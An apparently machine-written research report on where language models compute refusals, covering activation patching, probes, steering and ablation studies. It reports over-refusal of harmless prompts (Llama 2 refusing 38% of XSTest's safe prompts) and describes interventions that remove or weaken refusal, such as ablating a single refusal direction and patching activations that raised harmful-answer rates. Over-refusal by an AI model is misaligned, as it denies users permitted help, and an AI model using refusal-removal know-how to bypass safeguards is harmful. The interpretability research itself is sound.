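# Do the middle layers of language models decide refusals? Intent representations and the evidence on where refusal is computed

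## The claim, and the parts of a language model it concerns

Chat models are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation, answering most requests and refusing some. A well-behaved chat model explains how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, but declines to explain how to kill a person. Both requests appear in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful counterparts made by editing them as lightly as possible. GPT-4 answered every harmless prompt built around a word with two senses, and it refused all but one of the harmful prompts. The Llama 2 chat model of the time, with its original instructions in place, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright, including a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Röttger and colleagues attribute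 these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

So two requests can share most of their words and still part ways, one towards an answer and one towards a refusal. Where inside the model does that happen? One account points to the middle of the network. The early layers deal with the words. The middle layers then form an abstract representation of what the user wants and combine it with what the model may do, and the combination drives the refusal. ("Decide" is shorthand in this debate. It means that the outcome turns on what happens at some point in the computation, and nothing about deliberation.)

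### How a request becomes a refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a common subject of these experiments). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer's output combines newly processed information with the layer's input, as *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* describes. Each token position therefore carries a running sum from the first layer to the last, which researchers call the residual stream.

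Two kinds of component add to the vector at each token position. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and the MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer, transforms each position separately. Llama-2-7b, which much of the early work used, has 32 layers with 32 heads and one MLP in each, so 1,056 components could contribute to a refusal. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, chooses one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

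A token position can draw on earlier tokens through attention but not on later ones, so in "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" the vectors at "How do I kill a" are identical in every layer. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to check its experiments with a bomb and a cake. The two requests first differ at "Python" and "person", and attention heads have to carry that difference forward for it to affect the first word of the reply. To say where refusal is computed, one therefore has to specify both a layer and a token position, and the claim about middle layers specifies only the layer.

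Template tokens are fixed markers of the chat format that come between the request and the reply, ending the user's turn and starting the model's. They are the same for every request, so if the vectors at those positions differ between requests, the difference must come from earlier text. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures the refusal decision at one of these tokens because no new information arrives between that token and the start of the answer.

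Refusal comes largely from training done after a model has learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers and on human preferences between answers, and the resulting refusals tend to sound alike. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) studies how reliably models refuse when they choose words more randomly. It counted 91 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the model always chose the most likely next token, and 87 of them began "I'm sorry, but I". Experimenters can therefore often use the first word or two as a stand-in for the whole reply, although a model can start with an apology and then help anyway.

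### What counts as the middle

Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. It makes layers easier to compare across models, since layer 16 is at 0.5 in a 32-layer model but at 0.25 in a 64-layer one. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) chooses its layers this way, at relative depths of 0.36, 0.625 and 0.75. Two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth, but it is still a better guide to which layers correspond than the layer number alone.

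In this report, "middle layers" means those at a relative depth of about one third to two thirds, unless an author uses the term differently. Some do, and more than one apparent agreement between papers depends on these differences. *Panacea* (2025), a paper on restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning, discusses a result in which disabling the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat almost completely broke its safety behaviour. It takes this as evidence for the "middle layers", although those layers end at a relative depth of about 0.3. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) places the same model's middle stage at layers 16 to 24, or 0.5 to 0.75, which does not overlap with the layers in *Panacea*.

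### Four claims in one

The account bundles together four statements that can be true or false separately:

- (a) The middle layers hold information about the request's purpose.
- (b) That information is abstract. It concerns intent and constraints, and not just words or topic.
- (c) The refusal depends on it causally, so that changing the information changes the reply.
- (d) The decision happens there, and not earlier, later or in many places at once.

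A language model's activations can contain information without representing it abstractly. Researchers usually look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, which will use whatever separates its training examples. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained a probe to distinguish two kinds of refused request: harmful ones, and harmless tasks such as translating a sensitive sentence. It was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, but they suspected that it had picked up differences in wording, since the two sets of texts came from different sources. However, Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found that the same keyword produced different scores at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it. Keyword detection alone can't explain this, but sensitivity to context is not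 enough to show that the model represents intent.

A model can also encode information that has little effect on its reply. Frank reports that probes recognised politically sensitive questions with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy in four models, but the information they detected did not determine the response. The models behaved quite differently, with Qwen2.5-7B producing propaganda in 94% of its answers and GLM-4-9B giving accurate answers in 88%. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly found that the layers where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart were poor places to intervene. It replaced the harmful part of the activations with a harmless average at several layers and counted how often the model then complied with harmful requests. At the layers that best separated the prompts, compliance reached only 22% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Llama-3.1-8B.

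Even a causal effect would not establish the last statement. Cutting a telephone line halfway along ends the call, but that doesn't mean the conversation was taking place in the middle of the wire. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) edited a model's internal estimate of the user's intent without changing the request, and the refusal rate changed. The rate levelled off before reaching zero, so something else was also contributing. People who refer loosely to "the refusal layer" tend to skip the step from showing that a layer affects refusal to showing that refusal is decided there, and most of the real disagreement is about that step.

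### Early statements of the claim

*Refusal mechanisms*, a set of preliminary experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat posted in December 2023, gives something close to the full account. The experimenters used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. By patching between requests to make a bomb and requests to make a pie, they got the model to refuse to explain how to make a pie while still talking about pies. They concluded that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately. They proposed that early layers form a representation of the task, early-to-middle layers compute a harmfulness feature from it, and middle-to-late layers use both to produce the output.

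This hypothesis roughly matches the combining step of the claim, but it has a harmfulness feature where the claim has "what the model may do". A model might have different rules about the same question as a doctor's assistant than as a children's tutor, even though the question is equally harmful in both roles. Requests that differ only in the object to be made can't be used to distinguish harmfulness from what the model may do.

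Most later work has either adopted or disputed the account given by Zhou and colleagues. At each layer, they trained two weak classifiers, a linear one and a neural network with 100 neurons, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the residual stream at the request's last token. The harmful requests came from three existing benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. On the raw token vectors, the classifiers did no better than guessing. Their accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within a few layers, in both 32-layer and 80-layer models. Base models, which had not had safety training, gave about the same result. Zhou and colleagues inferred that models learn ethical concepts from ordinary text and recognise unethical requests early.

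They then examined the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an intermediate layer's vector to see which words it ranks highest. In Llama-2-7b-chat, emotional words appeared at around layers 16 to 24, positive for harmless requests and negative for harmful ones. The later layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The emotional words did not appear in base models. On this reading, safety training uses the middle layers to connect the early layers' recognition of harm to a refusal in the later layers, rather than teaching the model what is harmful.

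The claim of early recognition is the least secure part of this account. After one layer, the last position has had only one chance to collect information from the rest of the request, and what it can collect is mostly which words are there. The harmful and harmless requests were also written by different people, so a classifier could do well by telling their styles apart. Similar accuracy in base models fits that explanation as well as it fits an early grasp of ethics. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared whole activation vectors by the angle between them and found that harmful and harmless requests separate only from the middle layers onwards. The two results are compatible, because a classifier can use one small, consistent difference that barely changes the angle. But whether a model appears to recognise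 harm early depends heavily on how recognition is measured.

Zhou and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence for the middle stage. One was a measure of consistency. For each layer, they took the vector's five highest-scoring words for each request, found the five most common of these across all requests, and averaged the share of requests in which each appeared. Across seven chat models, those with higher consistency tended to give fewer harmful answers. The correlation was −0.516 for plain harmful requests and −0.810 for requests disguised to get past safety training. With only seven models, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

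The other was an intervention in which they replaced the last-position vector at layer 23 with one from a harmless request and counted harmful answers again. The rate rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7b, from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B, and from zero to 1.7% in Llama-2-7b-chat. The small rise in Llama-2-7b-chat is awkward for the theory, because that is the model whose middle layers illustrate it. The rise may have been small because the harmful request remained at earlier token positions, where attention heads above layer 23 could pick it up again. Layer 23 of 32 is at a relative depth of 0.72, so the experiment tests a point somewhat above the middle third.

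The evidence for the late stage is stronger. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* followed 17 refusals through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that "sorry" first became the leading candidate at layer 22 or 23 in every case, a relative depth of about 0.8. The paper states that this shows where the words emerge but does not identify where the refusal was decided.

Later statements of the claim assign the middle layers different roles. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* describes a small run of adjacent middle layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* sketches a sequence in which early-to-middle layers determine whether to refuse, and the middle layers write the result into the residual stream for later layers to read. In this sequence, the middle layers hold a decision that the model has largely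 made already. The sketch is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found one direction in each of 13 chat models whose removal stopped refusals. Hu and colleagues go further and say that the model constructs the refusal decision in its intermediate layers. Frank makes the more modest claim that an attention head in the intermediate layers starts the process but cannot produce a refusal without the later heads that amplify its signal.

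### The rival accounts

Few of the rivals deny that the middle layers contain something relevant. They dispute where the outcome is settled.

According to the early-layer account, refusal depends mainly on the layers nearest the input. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) removed layers from four models and found that the layers needed for refusal were mostly early. According to the late-layer account, recognizing a harmful request in the middle layers does not settle whether the model refuses. In *SafeDepth* (2026), even when a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful, changing the model's processing at one later layer could reverse the outcome.

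A third possibility is that many layers carry the refusal redundantly, so that it isn't located in any single one. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, a series of experiments on a 32-layer model, takes this position. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) is harder to classify, and is perhaps the most direct challenge to the middle-layer account. It starts from the familiar view that early layers process surface form, middle layers compose meaning and late layers produce output, and finds that the components that matter for refusal are concentrated in the early and late layers.

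Finally, the decision may not be made at any layer while the model reads the request, because the model keeps computing as it writes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies refusal in the text that reasoning models generate before they answer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that refusal in a multilingual model also depends on generation. The experimenters added a harm signal once at layer 10, while the model read the request, but it faded within about two layers and had no lasting effect. When they added it again at every generated token, the model refused.

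## How activation patching locates a decision

Much of the evidence on whether the middle layers decide refusals comes from activation patching. If copying one activation vector from the model's run on a refused request into its run on a nearly identical harmless one makes the model refuse, that vector carried something that matters for refusal. It is harder to work out what the vector carried and whether the model normally relies on it.

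### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps, which for refusal look like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ as little as possible but get different replies, such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?"
2. Run the model on one of them, the donor, and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the other, the recipient, but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. Everything downstream then computes as usual from the altered value.
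4. Compare the output with what the model gives for each prompt when nobody interferes.

The experimenter repeats this for every layer and token position, so a full sweep of a 32-layer model with a 20-token prompt takes 640 patched runs per pair.

The prompts have to be similar because a patch can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version shows where the model processes the language, and patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. The bomb and cake requests share the same grammar and verb, so a patch between them can't reveal where the model processes either. It also can't reveal where the model processes who is asking, which would matter for the part of the claim about what the model may do.

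The two prompts also need to line up token by token, which limits which pairs can be used. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied how models separate the senses of words like "bank". It had 156 to 167 usable sentence pairs per model when position didn't matter, but 66 to 86 for patching, which needed matching positions and more clearly different predictions.

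The interpretation of a patching result also depends on what is copied. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a strong effect from copying it at layer 16 doesn't mean that layer 16 added the relevant information, which may have been there since layer 5. Copying the output of a single attention head or MLP tests only that component's contribution.

### Scoring a patch

The raw score that a model gives to a possible next token is called its logit. Experimenters usually take the logit of a refusal word minus the logit of a compliance word. *Refusal mechanisms* used "Sorry" minus "Sure", so a positive number means that the model leans towards refusing. To compare patches across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the full distance between the two unpatched runs:

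normalised effect = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

In an example with invented numbers, the cake request scores −6, the bomb request scores +4, and the cake request with one activation from the bomb run scores −1. The normalised effect is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5, so the patch moved the score halfway from the cake request's to the bomb request's. The model would still explain how to make the cake, because −1 is below zero. An effect of 0.5 does not mean that half of the replies become refusals. The effect can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patched score of −8 would give −0.2, meaning the activation from the bomb run made refusal less likely.

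Counting refusals would be simpler, but it would hide partial effects. The count would miss a patch that moves the score from −6 to −1 but include one that moves it from −0.5 to +0.5, because only the second crosses zero. Probabilities can also distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

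### Sufficient and necessary

An interchange test copies activations in both directions between the bomb run and the cake run. Copying an activation from the bomb run into the cake run tests whether it is sufficient for refusal. The reverse copy tests whether the bomb run's original activation was necessary. If it was, replacing it should weaken the refusal.

Adding a signal and removing it can lead to different conclusions about its role, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two tiny circuits. Suppose that a model refuses only when two signals are both present, one for a dangerous object and one for a wish to make it. Adding one signal to a run that lacks both changes nothing, while removing one from a refused request ends the refusal, so each signal is necessary but not sufficient. Now suppose that either signal can trigger refusal by itself. Adding one is enough, but removing one when both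 are present changes nothing because the other is still there. *Refusal mechanisms* reports this second pattern in six attention heads, which could make the model refuse harmless requests, although the model still refused harmful ones without them.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives the rule that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. The rule is a reasonable first guess, but it fails for the circuit that needs both signals.

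The two directions can also give effects of different sizes. In the invented example, if the bomb request drops from +4 to +1 when it receives the cake activation, the normalised effect is (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3, for the same component and the same two prompts that gave 0.5 before. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities. Here the component's effect is 5 points when the rest of the model is processing a cake request and 3 points when the rest is processing a bomb request. The difference of −2 is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the model is also processing the harmful request, as it would if there were a backup.

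Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the gap can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves the rest of the model, and how sharply the later computation curves. When they ranked attention heads by importance in each direction, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where one word changed from singular to plural, but only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task that replaced all the names in the prompt. This is a good reason to use minimal pairs, although even a one-word edit may make a large difference by the middle layers. Prompts that differ only in "bomb" and "cake" lead to opposite replies, so their vectors have to diverge at some layer.

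### Two effects that appear in any model

If an experimenter patches the residual stream at every layer and position and plots the results as a grid, two regions will show strong effects however the model works. In the earliest layers, the vector at the object word encodes little more than the word itself, so copying it from the "bomb" prompt to the "cake" prompt swaps the request. In the final layers, the vector at the last token largely determines the first word of the reply, so copying it swaps the output. *Refusal mechanisms* reports both effects and calls them unsurprising.

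As depth increases, the patching effect fades at the object word and grows at the last token, because information has to travel from one to the other. This pattern would appear whether a model recognised "bomb" as dangerous in layer 3 or carried the bare word forward and recognised the danger only in layer 28. The depth at which the two effects cross therefore shows when information moved, but not whether that information represented "bomb", "dangerous" or "refuse".

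Evidence for a claim about the middle layers therefore has to come from patches that swap neither the request nor the output. *Refusal mechanisms* found an effect of this kind in layers 5 to 15, at a template token shortly after the object. Patching that token in layer 9 made the model refuse to explain pies. The model was still talking about pies, so the patch had not swapped the request, and it was at too early a layer and the wrong token to have simply swapped the output. This is the kind of evidence the claim needs, but layer 9 of 32 is at a relative depth of 0.28, slightly before the middle third.

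Late peaks should be interpreted with the same caution. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) patched the residual stream layer by layer with 256 pairs of prompts, in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B that they had trained to refuse in three different ways. The effect peaked in the late layers in all three models. In Llama, it was lowest at layer 12 and then rose, which the researchers interpret as early layers recognising harm and later ones carrying out the refusal. That may be right, but patches at the last token would produce a late peak even if refusal had been determined by layer 10, because the residual stream at that position gets closer to the output with each layer.

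Copying every position at once doesn't solve this problem. If the prompts' tokens line up, replacing the whole residual stream at any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the donor's, so the effect is exactly 1 at every layer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studies whether models that take audio input use a speaker's intonation, includes a more useful check. Patching the answer position at layer 1, before much information could have reached it, had almost no effect. A large effect would have suggested that swapping vectors disturbs the model whatever they contain.

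### Ways to misread a patch

Disturbance is the error that I would check for first if the numbers looked good, except that the numbers themselves often hide it.

 

In the invented example, a patch moved the cake request's score from −6 to −1. A patch that carries no information about harm could appear to work better simply by breaking the model. If it left the model with no preference between "Sorry" and "Sure", the score would be 0 and the normalised effect 0.6, higher than for the first patch. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this weakness of the logit difference and advise looking at the two logits separately, since the difference can rise when "Sure" falls, even if "Sorry" does not rise.

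A harmless donor gives a stronger check. The experimenter patches the cake run with an activation from another harmless request, such as one about a pie. If the pie activation produces as much refusal as the bomb activation, the bomb request's harmfulness didn't cause the refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that average activations from harmless prompts restored refusal as fully as those from harmful prompts, so the patch worked by disrupting the model's computation rather than by adding information about harm.

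A model can apologise and then help, or offer to help and then refuse, so the first words of a reply don't always show whether it refused. When *Refusal mechanisms* patched its six heads into a pie request, the reply began by saying the model was happy to help, then declined to give recipes with illegal ingredients. Reading full replies for every layer and position would take far too long, but it is feasible for the few where a sweep finds an effect.

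Some experimenters patch several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL with factual prompts, copying MLP outputs. When they patched one layer at a time, the effect had only a weak peak around layer 15. When they patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. The layers may do something together that none of them can do alone, but then the result applies to the window as a whole and gives no reason to single out its central layer.

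*Refusal mechanisms* used only 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all with the same wording except for the object. Preliminary tests with other templates gave similar results, but a dangerous object is only one reason to refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow sets of prompts for exploring and broad ones for confirming a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, also recommends trying new families of prompts, along with ablations and control patches of unrelated states.

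A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and the mixture may be one that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Copying whole vectors avoids this problem, but the copied vector is still surrounded by activations from another prompt.

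Such departures are often harmless, because later layers may ignore them. Grant and colleagues worry about cases where an unnatural state activates a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested for this by planting hidden pathways in four models, so that it was known when an intervention had used one. It then looked for the same signs of hidden pathway use in the unmodified models, on grammar and pronoun tasks, and found them in 0.0% of successful patches of the full vector.

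That is only partly reassuring. Their detector caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of activations was unusual. Methods that search for the most effective edit did much worse than plain copying. When Liu and Chen trained one such method on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on those pathways. Corrupting a prompt with random noise, as some early patching work did, is also risky. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on factual recall, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as those from swapping one word for another.

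Later layers can make up for damage to earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda put the recovered share at about 70%. A component can therefore look unnecessary even though the model normally relies on it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the compensation noisy and traced part of it to the step that rescales the residual stream.

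Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. Some later components always push against the main signal, in proportion to its strength. When an experimenter removes the signal, their opposition disappears too, which looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. If refusal works in the same way, a small effect from removing a middle-layer component is poor evidence that the component doesn't matter.

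### What probes, steering and ablation can add

A probe can detect information that may not determine the model's reply, as Frank found with politically sensitive questions. Scott and colleagues found that the vectors for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the model's predictions diverged most in the final layers. Someone who looked only for the clearest separation between vectors would therefore have chosen the middle layers.

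Steering has a different gap, because it shows that a vector can push the model towards refusal, but not that the model normally gets pushed that way. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. In an earlier study, probes had picked out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and steering those heads made its answers more truthful. With ordinary steering vectors, the chosen heads clearly beat random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then tried 24 single heads and found five that each worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, none of which had scored highly with the probe.

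Activation patching may correctly identify where a fact has its effect and still not help in deciding which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used patching to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited the weights of different layers to change those facts. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

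Steering is still useful despite these two results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared steering and patching on simple language tasks in six models. Where steering worked well, as with putting verbs into the past tense, patching fully recovered the behaviour at particular layers in four or five of the models. For two tasks where steering failed, patching recovered nothing at any layer in five of the six. Steering can be good evidence of whether a model has a usable representation of something, but it is much weaker evidence of where the model uses it.

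Ablation comes closest to the necessity test, but it is less precise. Swapping "bomb" for "cake" leaves the rest of the request in place, while setting a component to zero removes everything the component was doing. For instance, disabling the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat broke its safety behaviour, but the model could have lost its ability to understand the request at all. Replacing a component's output with its average is less disruptive, but Ahmad and colleagues show that zeros, averages and swaps remove different amounts of the signal, so results from the three methods aren't directly comparable.

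Ablating more of a model's components can even reduce its performance less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to identify which of two people a sentence refers to, and the model's preference for the right name fell by 4.75 logits. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The remaining heads had pushed the model towards the wrong name when only the 26 were ablated.

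*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component can matter in activation patching even if its own weights don't implement the behaviour. For example, a harm signal may take effect in a middle layer, while the weights that computed it are in earlier layers.

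## What the middle layers encode about a request

Requests to kill a Python process and to kill a person differ in wording, topic, harmfulness and what the user wants, so almost any method would find that a model's middle layers represent them differently. To support the first two parts of the middle-layer claim, the difference has to concern the user's purpose and persist when the words and topic change. Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are easy to train and easy to over-interpret.

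### Training a probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest in a fairly typical way. The model reads each prompt, and the experimenter saves the residual stream after one layer, averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a vector x of 4,096 numbers. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, then finds a weight for each number and an offset b such that

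score = w · x + b

tends to be positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. Only the part of x that lies along the weight vector w affects the score, so the probe ignores everything else in the activations. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where a probe works best.

A probe's perfect accuracy on its training prompts is weak evidence of what a layer encodes. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half about subjects politically sensitive in China and half about comparable subjects elsewhere. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested in all nine models. But probes that separated food from technology were also 100% accurate, and so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, from layer 3 of Qwen3-8B onwards. With 4,096 weights and only 48 prompts to fit, a probe can learn almost any labelling.

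Testing on new prompts removes this problem. When Frank held some prompts back from training, the probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, while those with true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. A stricter test holds back a whole category, for example by training on every sensitive subject except Tibet and testing on Tibet. Frank later used this test and reports 91% to 100% accuracy for the political probes and chance for the shuffled ones.

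So the models represent something that these subjects have in common, but it need not be intent. One of Frank's pairs consists of the questions of what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. The user's purpose is the same in both, and only the topic changes. A probe trained on such pairs would be just as accurate if the model represented nothing about why the user was asking.

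The shared feature can also be as superficial as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, all end with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless ones, mostly don't. A classifier that checked only the punctuation could separate the two almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training, but any study that compares two such datasets could have a similar unnoticed problem.

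### Harm or vocabulary

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that probes detect wording. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the prompts was 84% to 100% accurate on the same task, and usually above 95%.

GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these prompts as malicious, so their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer resembled the originals, which shows that the probes had largely learned the phrasing of harmful prompts.

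Probes trained to detect harmful prompts can generalize poorly at every layer tested, including the middle one. Wang and colleagues tested probes from the first, middle and last layers on harmful prompts from a dataset not used in training. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probes caught 33%, 46% and 43% of the prompts, respectively. The middle layer also did best in Gemma-3-4B, while the last layer did best in Llama-3.1-8B, but the results were poor in all three models.

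These results are better evidence about the probes than about the models. The training data contained few harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, so relying on phrasing did not hurt a probe's accuracy in training. The activations could have contained a better signal that the probe did not need to use. Wang and colleagues argue that the models do understand harmfulness, because they classified prompts with 96.5% to 100% accuracy when asked directly. But those prompts came from ordinary datasets, where the wording is usually enough to identify a harmful prompt, and did not include the bread prompts.

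Training on XSTest gives a fairer test, because its alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless prompts. Tsatsos also tested each probe on a type of prompt not seen in training, along with the harmful prompts that matched that type. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 across four models, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. That gap of 0.15 to 0.20 is good evidence that the activations contain information beyond the prompt's vocabulary.

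The gap shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark for over-refusal. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the smallest advantage, in Llama-3.1-8B, was only 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly found that word counts do well on some safety benchmarks, especially when the same distinctive keywords appear in training and testing, and much worse when experimenters hold those keywords back or match them between classes.

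A harm probe therefore seems to respond partly to harm and partly to the appearance of harm, in proportions that depend on its training data. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the multilingual model Sarvam-30B has a harm direction that works across languages, which a list of English trigger words could not do.

Safety training doesn't seem to create this signal either. Tsatsos trained the probes on base models and then applied them, unchanged, to the chat versions of those models. On XSTest, the AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. Llorente-Saguer found that the signal was just as readable in models whose refusal mechanism others had removed, so a model can have the signal without refusing.

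### Same words, different purpose

Evidence about intent has to come from prompts that keep the same words but change the purpose. Frank's prompts, built around a single keyword, are a small example. At layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, they scored +6.2 when the framing was tourism and up to +8.2 when it was explicitly political. Layer 16 is at a relative depth of about 0.44, inside the middle third.

But a question about visiting a square and a question about a massacre there also differ in topic. The score may measure how political the whole prompt is, and the model may have no separate representation of what the user wants from the answer.

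Kwon (2026), *They Infer What You Meant*, comes much closer to isolating purpose, although it does not study refusal. In each of its 120 messages, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Only the opening clause shows which they want, for example by saying that they are proud of the thing or by asking for blunt comments. The message always ends with the same words. The probe reads the model's state after this identical text, just before the model replies, so only the opening clause can change what the probe reads.

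A probe could still learn that the word "proud" goes with recognition. Kwon therefore wrote eight differently worded versions of each purpose, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A word-count classifier scored 0.48 on this test, slightly below guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe did much better:

| Layer | Relative depth | Accuracy on unseen wording |
|---|---|---|
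| 6 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the probe's improvement came in the middle third of the layers. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, the probe was perfect at every layer, including layer 6. This difference is the best evidence that the middle layers compute something about purpose, at least in this model. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probe had already reached 0.99 by layer 10, a relative depth of 0.31, so not every model computes this in the middle third.

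Kwon ran two further tests to check simpler explanations. Only the prompts asking for criticism contained an instruction, so the probe might have detected instructions. When both kinds of prompt contained one, accuracy was still 0.90 to 1.00 in four models, though word counts now reached 0.69. Kwon also removed the stated preference, so the model had to infer it. For example, saying that a birdhouse is a birthday present for one's mother suggests that the user wants praise, while saying that it is going into a portfolio suggests that they want scrutiny. Probes identified the implied purpose with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy across six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts.

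Messages about birthdays also tend to be warmer in tone than messages about portfolios. To check whether this affected the results, Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, and the reverse. Accuracy fell to between 0.63 and 0.83, which is above chance but well below the main results, so the probes had probably been relying partly on warmth rather than inferred intent.

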